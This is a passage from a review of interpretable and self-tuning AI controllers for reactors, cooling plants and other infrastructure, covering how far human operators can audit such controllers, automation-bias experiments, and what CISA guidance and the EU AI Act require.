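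The optimiser is easier to check than the network, because engineers have written down its objective, its limit and its model of the reactor. Beja-Battais and colleagues recommend keeping the optimiser in control and using the network for the starting guess, which cut computing time by about 15 per cent. The optimiser then determines the final plan, much as a small verified program determines the final output in Sha's sorting example. Even so, four of the 1,000 runs with guesses from the largest network broke the limit, possibly because the optimiser stops after 30 attempts at improving its plan.

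This reactor may not need the network. The optimiser alone took about 348 seconds to run a 48-hour simulation, including about 20 seconds to simulate the reactor itself. Each decision therefore took roughly a tenth of a second, and a real plant would allow a minute. The network could matter more on slower industrial computers, and it saved the most time after sudden changes in demand.

### A language model that relies on test results

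In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) want one model that engineers could adapt to many reactors, instead of designing a controller for each plant. They started from a small language model with 360 million parameters. It receives the present power and the target power as text and writes six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each of two banks of control rods. The reactor simulator KOMODO carries out the command and returns the final power. The model gives one command per run and cannot correct it afterwards.

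Training had two phases. The model first learned what a valid rod command looks like, using commands without power data. It then learned which commands produce which changes in power. When the team skipped the first phase, only 0.3 per cent of the model's commands brought the power within 5 per cent of the target.

The team trained versions on three amounts of data and ran 2,000 new simulations with each.

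| Training examples | Within 5% of target | Within 1% of target | Runs more than 10% off | Commands that moved only bank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% | 771 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% | 89 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0 | 76% |

These scores aren't comparable with those of the French network, which had to control a reactor for 48 hours while staying within a limit. The team also repeated the training on a second, simpler simulator, where more than 94 per cent of commands came within 1 per cent.

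Nobody can read the mechanism inside the model, so Lee and colleagues point to its success rates and to patterns in its choices. Only 30 per cent of the training examples moved bank 2 alone, but about three quarters of the model's commands did. They think the model learned to favour bank 2 because that bank starts partly inserted, where each step has more effect on the reaction.

They tested this by training another version on two starting positions and then swapping the banks' positions. Commands that moved only bank 1 rose from 18 to 41 per cent, and those that moved only bank 2 fell from 80 to 47 per cent. This is their best evidence, because the result matched the explanation's prediction and could have contradicted it. However, moving bank 2 alone was still the most common choice after the swap, so the explanation is incomplete.

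Other parts of the paper's account are weaker. The version trained on 1,000 examples favoured bank 2 just as strongly but missed the target in most runs, so the preference by itself doesn't show that a model has learned what works. The paper's figures also cast doubt on its claim that the best version moves both banks at once only when simpler moves would not be enough. That version gave 75 commands to move both banks, and 52 of them missed the 5 per cent band. Every run with a power change of 10 per cent or more succeeded, so the misses must all have come from smaller changes, where one bank should normally be enough.

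Lee and colleagues state that their results do not show the model is safe to deploy. They did not test sensor faults or damaged equipment, and the model's output includes no measure of confidence. They suggest that, in the near term, the model should propose commands for a person or another program to test in a simulator before anyone uses them.

The team also tried a much simpler controller, a table of six gains, one each for small, medium and large increases and decreases in power. It multiplies the requested change in power by the matching gain to get the rod movement, so anyone can predict its command with a calculator. It came within 5 per cent of the target in 75.8 per cent of runs, including every run in four of the six categories. Most of its failures were large reductions in power, where only 16.9 per cent of runs succeeded because rods already deep in the core have little further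 effect. An engineer could keep the table where it works and use a learned controller only for large reductions, although the team did not test this combination.

### Trees, formulas and ordinary gains

There are at least three other ways to make a learned controller readable. None of the experiments below involved a nuclear reactor.

Engineers can make a neural network controller easier to read by copying it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in a command. If the tree learns only from recorded examples of the network's commands, small errors carry the machine into states that the examples don't cover. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method that runs the tree and records the network's command for each state the tree reaches. Training on these new examples then gives more weight to states where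 a wrong action would do more harm.

In a master's project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, copied a network of about 67,000 parameters into a tree that asks at most seven questions. Both balanced a pole on a simulated cart. The students recorded how the network recovered after random disturbances, and gave the tree one ready-made quantity:

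urgency = θ + Kω,

where θ is the pole's angle, ω is its angular velocity and K is a fixed number. The tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 tests, as the network had. But the tree could apply only a limited set of forces, so it kept switching direction, which would wear out real actuators, and the pole swayed instead of standing still. The paper's figures for the size of the sway contradict each other.

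Fifty successes are also weak evidence of safety. A controller that failed in 2.2 per cent of runs, as the better reactor network did, would pass all 50 tests about a third of the time.

Other studies have also used decision trees without losing performance. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trees matched a network over 100 trials of a similar balancing task. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) extracted trees to control heating and cooling in buildings, and report that the trees outperformed existing model-based reinforcement learning.

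**Searching for a formula or program.** A search can also look for a short set of rules directly, without copying a network. *Kozax* (2025) argues for this because a copy depends on the quality of the network and may lose information. In *BASIL* (2025), an evolutionary search found a controller with three rules and seven conditions for a simulated two-link arm that must swing itself up. A controller loses a point for every step it takes, and the rules averaged −75.1, better than a neural network's −94.2. The comparison covers only one kind of network, and the task is much simpler than running a plant.

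Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, worked on a problem closer to that of the French study. He used a decision tree to imitate a model predictive controller on a simulated chemical reactor. Each branch of the tree ends in a short formula instead of a fixed command, so the command can vary smoothly within the branch. He reports performance comparable to the original controller's.

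A language model can also write the program. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model proposes a short control program and an ordinary optimiser chooses the numbers in it. On simulated benchmarks, this worked better than leaving the whole search to the language model. This division could also make later retuning easier to follow, because the optimiser can change the numbers without changing the program.

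The AI can also keep a conventional controller's formula and choose only its gains. In *Data-efficient Auto-tuning with Bayesian Optimization*, Neumann-Brosig, Marco and colleagues (2018) did this on a real throttle valve. Their tuner consistently beat manual calibration after a small number of experiments. The controller stayed as readable as before, though the experiment doesn't show how well a neural network could have controlled the same valve.

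In *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design*, Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues (2022) converted a learned policy into PID gains, because engineers find that form easier to interpret. They tested the result on a simulated cart and pole.

### When the explanation goes out of date

The main objection to this approach is that the controller may retune itself after someone has written an explanation of it. The explanation may then be false, and operators may trust it anyway.

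A rule based on the students' urgency formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the controller pushes right when the urgency is positive and left when it is negative, with K = 0.5. The pole is leaning right by 0.05 radians and swinging back at 0.15 radians a second:

0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.025, so the controller pushes left.

After retuning, K is 0.2:

0.05 + 0.2 × (−0.15) = 0.02, so the controller pushes right.

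The rule looks almost the same, but an operator who relies on the old version will expect a push in the wrong direction.

The problem is worse when a network runs the machine and the readable tree only summarizes the network. Retraining the network doesn't update the tree, which may then be wrong. If the tree itself runs the machine, engineers can print the current version at any time.

#### Limiting what may change

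Designers can fix the controller's structure and let the AI adjust only a few numbers within set limits. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the system returns to its original gains if a running measure of performance crosses a threshold. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) searches only near the existing tuning for the smallest change in the gains that makes a failing loop meet its specification.

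Guerrero, González and Rojas (2026), in *UQ-ACE*, add a stability check to that approach. Their problem is to find new parameters θ that

minimise the distance from θ to θ₀, subject to adequate performance and stability,

where θ₀ is the present tuning. The answer also explains the change, for example by showing that a gain of 1.8 fails and that 1.5 is the nearest value that passes. Before trying a candidate on the machine, the method calculates how likely it is to be stable under many models that fit the recorded data. In the one-variable loop, a gain of 1.8 is stable only if the machine's response b is below about 1.11. If a tenth of the plausible values of b were higher than that, the gain would have a 90 per cent chance of being stable, and a 95 per cent threshold would reject it. In simulations of a compressor, the method kept unstable candidates off the machine.

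Small changes can still add up, as with the Willow agent's clipped updates. Ten increases of 5 per cent, each measured from the latest value, would raise a gain by 63 per cent. Engineers should therefore measure the limit from the last tuning they tested.

#### Deriving a new explanation each time

If the controller changes once a day, engineers could produce a new explanation and repeat the tests each time. The French team's networks take at most ten minutes to train, and 1,000 test runs at about 20 seconds each take under six hours on one processor core, so the work could be done overnight. This would suit a controller like BCOOLER, whose developers retrained its networks daily, but not one that retunes itself every minute.

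Someone also has to read the new explanation. A newly fitted tree may test different conditions in a different order even if the controller behaves almost as before, so comparing two printed trees could be misleading. Engineers could instead run both versions on the same few hundred situations and list the ones where the commands differ. The list would include the changed push in the pole example if a similar situation was among those tested.

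#### Explaining the tuning rule

A fixed tuning rule stays the same however often the controller changes its settings. For example, the MH-96 controller in the X-15 raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate, and this rule stayed the same throughout a flight.

Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert's *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (2024) presents a method for generating rules about which parameters are worth tuning and which to leave alone. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared giving users this information as a chart, as rules and as plain text. Chakraborty and colleagues designed their method for physical systems but report results on mathematical test functions and on tuning machine-learning software. The rules come from the Bayesian optimiser's data, so they too go out of date when the machine drifts. Schoellig and colleagues still list detecting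 such changes and retuning the controller as research directions for the field.

However, an X-15 pilot who knew the rule still would not have known the current gain, and a tuner that is itself a neural network has no short rule to explain. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes one such tuner. Its developers had not yet compared it with an ordinary table of gains, so nobody knows whether it performs better than the more readable table.

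For a self-tuning controller, the safest of these choices is probably a fixed formula whose gains may move only within tested limits, because one explanation then covers every setting the controller can reach. Such a controller still needs a record of its gains, but Guerrero and colleagues point out that industrial plants often store years of measurements and setpoints without the gains. If engineers know the formula and the data are varied enough, they can work out the missing gains from the recorded inputs and commands. They could hardly recover the thousands of weights in a neural network this way.

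## Whether operators can audit the AI while it acts

A readable controller helps an operator only if the operator has time to read it. A cooling AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking a day's decisions takes 9.6 hours. A fusion controller with a 50-millisecond cycle makes 20 decisions a second, so at the same rate a person would need 40 minutes to check one second of operation.

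### What a person can check at each speed

A controller needs r/T reviewers, where r is the time to review one decision and T is the time between decisions. If the ratio is above 1, a single reviewer falls further behind with every cycle. In the table, r is always two minutes.

| Controller | Time between decisions | Reviewers on duty at all times | What people can realistically check |
|---|---|---|---|
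| BCOOLER's networks, retrained daily | 1 day | 0.001 | Each new version |
| Cooling settings | 5 minutes | 0.4 | Trends and limits, plus a sample of decisions |
| The French reactor network, in simulation | 1 minute | 2 | Trends and limits |
| DIII-D's heating controller | 50 milliseconds | 2,400 | The design beforehand and the record afterwards |

Two minutes is far too short to judge a new network, but even a two-hour daily review would take only a twelfth of the hours of one post staffed around the clock. The cooling settings are a borderline case. One person could review them all, but it would take 40 per cent of every shift, and Google's operators had already complained about the effort of vetting recommendations.

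Whether operators can audit the AI as it acts depends on how many settings each decision contains, as well as how often it makes decisions. A BCOOLER decision contains twelve settings, so an operator with two minutes to review it has ten seconds for each. At that pace, reading the Willow agent's 1,582 settings would take 4.4 hours, but the agent revised them every one to ten minutes.

Software can reduce the work by flagging unusual values. BCOOLER chooses 12 × 288 = 3,456 settings a day. If the settings follow a normal distribution, software that flags any setting more than three standard deviations from its usual value for that weather and load will flag about 0.27 per cent of them by chance. That is about nine a day, or 19 minutes' work. The usual values must come from a period when engineers had tested the controller, because software that keeps updating them will not flag a slow drift.

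An operator could also check 30 decisions a day at random, which takes an hour. If 29 of the day's 288 decisions are bad, the sample will almost certainly include one. If only three are bad, the chance of seeing any of them is 28 per cent. Sampling therefore finds persistent faults but will probably miss a rare dangerous command.

The operator also has to finish the check in time to act. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes how power-grid operators work with a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the room that must stay below 27 °C is at 24 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, it will reach the limit in six minutes. The fallback cooling needs three minutes to take effect, so the operator has three minutes to decide. If the check takes two of those, one minute is left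 to notice the problem.

Some railways are exploring supervision that suits these limits. An AI reschedules trains and carries out its own decisions, while supervisors review its overall performance and adjust numbers such as the delay at which it intervenes.

### People who checked the data and still missed the error

Operators can check a system poorly even when they have enough time. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that normally ran by itself. When a valve or sensor failed, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student had to control the affected part of the system.

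One group of 14 students worked without help. The other three groups, also of 14, had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. In one of these groups, the aid also listed the necessary actions, and in another it carried them out once the student agreed.

While the aid was right, students with it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for those without it, and students with the most automated version were the fastest. When the aid then gave one wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed its advice, even though the researchers had warned them that it was not perfect and that they should check what it said. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

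Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, who slowed down when the numbers didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log of which screens an operator opened would have recorded these eleven checks as complete.

The experiment also found a small loss of skill, though the researchers call the evidence for it weak. After two hours with the aid, all the students went back to working alone. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed actions kept the oxygen level within its range better than at the start, thanks to practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. All three groups could still diagnose faults, so the loss affected the job that the most automated aid had taken over.

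Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice from an automated aid improved the pilots' decisions, but with wrong advice they did worse than with none, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains why supervisors lose track of what a machine is doing. A person in direct control plans, chooses and acts, while a person who monitors only compares readings with patterns learned earlier. Self-tuning makes monitoring harder because it changes those patterns. An operator may be comparing current readings with how the plant responded in spring, before the controller changed its settings.

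### From students to licensed crews

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 experiments. When automation did more of a task, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload. But their performance dropped further when the automation failed, and they were less aware of what was going on. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

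*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) challenged the effect. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and models the whole plant. A computer system helped with the procedures to varying degrees. The crews' awareness improved as the automation did more, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

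Wickens and colleagues, who were defending their own theory, replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve at the simulated plant failed while the support system kept working. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

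The objection about the valve is the important one. The nuclear study provides some evidence that good automation helps a crew deal with a broken plant, but little evidence about how a crew would cope if the AI were at fault, which is what an auditor needs to know.

Laboratory results could overstate or understate how well plant operators check the AI. Manzey's students faced a new fault about every seven minutes, so they had reason to stay alert, whereas a plant operator may wait months for one. But licensed operators have years of experience, written procedures and colleagues who may spot a mistake. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts on a complex simulation and confirmed only some of the laboratory findings.

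Researchers often have to use students because operators are hard to recruit. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* gives this reason for studying 23 college students instead of nuclear operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reproduced the conditions of a formaldehyde plant for 92 participants, most of them master's students. Work on power grids is at an even earlier stage. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) developed a thorough test of how operators use a neural network's advice and tried it on one pilot participant. The test measures operators' speed, trust and heart rate, and how far the grid exceeds its limits.

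Many experiments also study AI that suggests actions rather than taking them. In six of the studies covered by *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, the automation made a proposal and the participant judged it. GridOptions, an AI tool already in use in a grid control room, likewise offers operators plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the decision to them, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). A self-tuning controller usually acts without asking, so nothing prompts the operator to check it.

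### Whether explanations help people find errors

The most encouraging figures come from factory inspection. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which inspectors saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The share of defects they found rose from 82 to 93 per cent, and they worked just as fast. But a heatmap points to a spot on a product, where the inspector can look for the defect. An operator can't check a cooling AI's reason for raising a setpoint in the same way, because that reason is a prediction about the next 15 minutes.

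The 2026 study measured whether explanations made people feel they understood and trusted the AI, which is a poor guide to whether they can find its errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that some experiments found that explanations raised trust even when they were wrong, while others found that nonsensical ones lowered it. In a small clinical study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 on average when it gave explanations and 7.3 when it didn't, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One participant who trusted the AI underperformed.

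People may not read the AI's explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) analysed data from 283 participants who weren't experts in the task. In 44.8 per cent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and most of them failed an attention test hidden inside it. They still did the task fairly well, so many were probably judging the data for themselves.

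The median time for a final decision in that study was 5.9 seconds. At that speed, a person could approve all 288 cooling decisions in 28 minutes instead of 9.6 hours. This would solve the workload problem, but the person would skip most of the checking. A supervisor's approval rate and speed therefore need as much scrutiny as the AI's decisions.

Newer studies measure people's decisions more directly. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records operators' judgements before and after they see the AI's explanation. Comparing the two shows how often operators abandon a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, which a trust questionnaire can't measure. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people recruited online looked for the causes of an agent's failures, some with explanations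 and some without. Neither study involved plant operators watching a controller retune itself.

### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out four ways of dividing control between people and AI in critical infrastructure. It mainly covers embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine. The last column of the table applies the arithmetic above to each of the four.

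| Mode | The person's role | Where they would use it | Speed at which it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | Any, if the built-in limits and fallback work unaided |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can override | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Minutes or slower |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | A few decisions an hour |
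| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Any, if the limits are in place beforehand |

For energy, they recommend people on or in the loop, and in command during large outages. Transport, water and farming would normally have someone on the loop, and someone in the loop when a decision could affect safety. Hospitals would have people in the loop by default. Spacecraft and other machines in harsh environments could run by themselves or with someone on the loop, while people made the mission's strategic choices.

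Most of the examples are robots that inspect pipelines, pylons or cables, or vehicles that move people and goods. Human approval is practical for an inspection robot that occasionally needs permission to close a valve. It is less practical for a cooling controller in the same energy sector, which may act 288 times a day, so operators can't reliably choose a mode of oversight by sector.

The modes also conflict when a decision is both dangerous and urgent. Sharma and Pursiainen want human approval where mistakes could cause major harm, and full automation where people are too slow. A command that holds a fusion plasma in place meets both conditions. For such cases, they would allow automation only if the design and its safeguards ensure safety, so safety depends on the interlocks and the fallback controller.

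The paper acknowledges a weakness in putting people in command during a crisis: stress narrows their attention and makes misjudgements more likely. Limits and escalation rules are therefore more useful if people write them in advance, and on a machine with a 50-millisecond cycle, people have no time to write them during the crisis.

The paper allows several modes to operate at once, which suits self-tuning controllers if designers apply different modes to the controller's actions and to changes in the controller itself. At a plant like BCOOLER's, software could check every setting, an operator could watch the trends, and an engineer could approve each day's new network before it went live. A controller that adjusts its gains every cycle changes too fast for this kind of approval, so people can approve only its tuning rule and the range within which the gains may move.

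### Added safety or somebody to blame

People catch problems that software misses. Penkov noticed that the sputtering machine had no discharge, and the physicists in Lausanne recognised a misuse of the coils that no rule had forbidden. Even in Manzey's experiment, 24 of the 42 students with the aid (57 per cent) rejected its wrong diagnosis. A supervisor who stops that share of an AI's serious mistakes is well worth having, provided the process is slow enough for them to intervene.

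The danger is that engineers will overestimate how well a supervisor catches the AI's errors. Engineers who tested people without the aid would have expected them to miss 1 fault in 14, but with the aid they missed 6 in 14. If an AI proposed ten harmful actions a year, engineers using the first rate in a safety assessment would expect the supervisor to miss 0.7 of them, but at the second rate the supervisor would miss 4.3. These rates come from students facing a single wrong diagnosis, so they don't apply directly to a real plant, but they show why engineers should measure a supervisor's performance with the AI running.

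The case against supervision in name only is strongest for fast machines. A person assigned to watch a 50-millisecond controller can't stop a bad command in time, even with a legal duty to oversee it, but may still have to answer for it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomy blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. After the X-15 crash, the first board speculated about the pilot's disorientation.

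A plant can test whether its operators can supervise the AI in practice. Trainers could insert faults into a simulator running at the AI's normal speed and count how often operators notice and respond before it is too late to act. If operators rarely succeed, the safety assessment should not count them as a safeguard, and the people who chose the design should be held responsible for the risk. Operators also need clear authority to stop the AI, which some at Yokkaichi were not sure they had.

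### What makes a takeover workable

An alarm is more useful when it includes evidence. The X-15's malfunction lights did not show Adams that his heading was drifting. In a cooling plant, an alarm could show the operator what is wrong and how long there is to act: "Supply water 7.0 °C on sensor A, 8.6 °C on sensor B. Fallback needed within 3 minutes."

But an alarm that gives a reason is also automated advice, and the reason may be wrong. The students who followed the false diagnosis had access to readings that contradicted it but passed over them too quickly. An alarm should therefore show the readings that could disprove its diagnosis next to the values the diagnosis predicts, so that a mismatch is hard to overlook. Alarms should also be rare. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can slow operators down and cause them to misread important information.

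Operators need to practise the task the AI normally does for them, because Manzey's students got worse at the task that automation had performed for them. They should also rehearse taking over during a disturbance, when the plant is much harder to run. In earlier experiments by the same group, people who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept its advice without checking it. Manzey and colleagues likewise found in their second experiment that one failure affected people more than a long run of good advice. Trainers could therefore include occasional wrong advice in simulator sessions.

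Practising manual control on the real plant uses extra steam. Yokogawa says its AI uses 40 per cent less steam than manual control at Yokkaichi, so manual control uses about 67 per cent more than the AI. Running the valves by hand for one day a month would raise the year's steam use by about 2 per cent. That increase seems acceptable at a plant where the only fallback is a skilled operator. Operators might also train in the simulator that engineers used to train the AI, with no risk to the product.

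An operator taking over needs to know how the controller differs from the version that engineers last tested. In the one-variable loop, a display could show the gain (1.8), the estimated machine response (1.05), and the response at which that gain becomes unstable (1.11). The operator would see that a further rise of about 6 per cent in the response would destabilise the machine. The display should also show the age of the estimate, since the controller cannot update it while the loop is quiet.

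The same screen should mark the AI's experiments. It should also show whether the fallback is using its own verified gains and whether the machine can still recover from its current state. If the machine can't recover, the operator's next step is an emergency shutdown.

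## What regulators ask of hardware that changes its own settings

Regulators usually assess and approve one version of a machine, then ask for a new assessment when somebody changes it. This works badly for a self-tuning controller, which may differ from the assessed version within a day of starting work. Some authorities have begun to address this, mostly by asking for a way to return to ordinary control or by letting manufacturers declare the changes in advance.

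### Nine agencies' advice on industrial AI

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven other agencies from the US, Europe, Canada and New Zealand. Operational technology means programmable systems, such as building management systems, that monitor or control physical equipment. The document is non-binding advice.

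In the passage closest to self-tuning, CISA and ASD's ACSC discuss AI that updates control logic, the program that determines how equipment responds. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend points at which a person has to step in, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state. In the room that must stay below 27 °C, for example, the AI might adjust its own gains freely while two thermometers are within 0.5 °C of each other, but need a person's approval for any further change once they differ by more. The operator would then make a few decisions instead of 288 a day.

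The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Read strictly, this would discourage Google's cooling system, which acts every five minutes without human approval. Such a system could more easily accommodate points where a human can intervene.

Several other recommendations need something extra when the controller retunes itself. The right-hand column is an inference from the cases above.

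| The agencies' advice | What self-tuning adds |
|---|---|
| Log the AI's inputs and outputs with times, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines | The log also needs the controller's parameters, because the same reading can produce a different command after retuning |
| Keep a known good state, so that staff know when to restore the system from a backup | The saved settings may no longer suit the hardware |
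| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below safety limits | The fallback needs gains that the AI has not changed |
| Agree with the vendor when the operator can disable AI features | The operator needs separate switches for the learning and for the controller |

The known good state is the hardest of these requirements to meet. A gain of 1.8 saved when the machine's response b is 1 will make the loop unstable if an operator restores it after b has drifted to 1.2. Staff should therefore record the hardware conditions under which each saved setting passed its tests, and measure those conditions again before restoring the setting.

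The last row matters when an operator distrusts a recent change but not the whole controller. Freezing the parameters stops further changes and keeps the plant running on its current settings, whereas disabling the AI switches the plant to a fallback that may be less efficient. A contract that mentions only "AI features" could leave the operator with one switch for both.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to the network. This suits an AI that only gives advice. A cloud controller like Google's has to send commands back, so the owner would need an intermediary that checks each command, as Google's on-site control system does.

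Their firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false information. The Duke laboratory's arrangement is broadly compatible with this, since its agent writes the scripts but an ordinary program or a person decides whether they may run. It is less clear whether a language model is making a safety decision when it calibrates a sensor that an interlock relies on, since a wrong calibration would change when the interlock acts.

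The agencies recommend interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. But they acknowledge that these tools are intended for developers, and that it is unclear whether the tools are adequate for operational technology. An owner therefore can't satisfy the advice on oversight just by buying a controller that comes with explanation tools. The agencies also tell owners to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses.

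### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, point 2, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of what is and is not covered.

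| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It limits physical harm to people and vehicles |
| Pressure sensing in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Forecasting demand to optimise an electricity grid | No | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
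| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |
| Forecasting grid imbalances | No | It has no direct link to potential harm, although errors could affect grid stability |

The examples come from guidelines that were still in draft after the consultation in summer 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

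McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists as a further condition that the organisation using the AI must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a smaller one.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, is meant to clarify what a safety component is. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety tasks such as performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

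Most self-tuning controllers fall between those last two rules. A data-centre cooling AI is probably outside the high-risk class, because its purpose is to save energy and, if it fails, the computers usually shut down before anybody gets hurt. An AI that runs a district heating network to save fuel has a similar purpose, but if its failure could burst a pipe or leave homes unheated in winter, its provider could not rely on the optimisation exception alone.

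Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but that it could function without. Few plants can function without their main controller, so most main controllers seem not to fit this description. Yet the Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, so being part of the control system does not disqualify a controller.

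Several of the Commission's exclusions depend on safety systems that work independently of the AI. This rewards good engineering, but an AI that runs a plant closer to its limits can trigger the safety system more often and so raise the accident rate. If the AI is classed as not high-risk because that system exists, the Act does not require the logs that would reveal the change, though other safety law may still require them.

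The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act moved machinery to a part of the Act where few of its provisions apply directly. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which would cover many experiments like those on quantum processors and fusion plasmas if they took place in the EU.

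### When the duties start

High-risk infrastructure AI must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, must comply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned water company that installs a controller in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, provided the design stays the same. How the Act treats learning determines whether a controller that keeps changing its own parameters still has the same design.

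### Logs, stop buttons and feedback loops

The amendments left Articles 12, 14 and 15 unchanged. They contain the duties that matter most for a self-tuning controller.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify situations that could make the system dangerous or amount to a "substantial modification", a change large enough to need a new assessment. A self-tuning controller's log should therefore show when its settings approach the limits of the range its provider assessed.

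Organisations using the system must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. A cooling plant can easily store this much data, since recording twelve settings every five minutes produces about 630,000 values in six months. But six months is too short to compare one summer with the next, as an engineer would do to distinguish a slow change in the controller from the effect of the weather. A plant with seasonal loads should therefore keep its logs for at least two years.

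**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or override that output;
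- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement suits a cooling plant, where the button can hand control to fixed rules. For a fusion plasma, the button would have to start an automatic rampdown, and somebody would have to press it before the plasma was lost. The Article ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room for automatic protection on machines that are too fast for people to react to. It does not set a rate at which operators must detect the AI's mistakes, although experiments suggest that operators can miss them even with access to the right readings.

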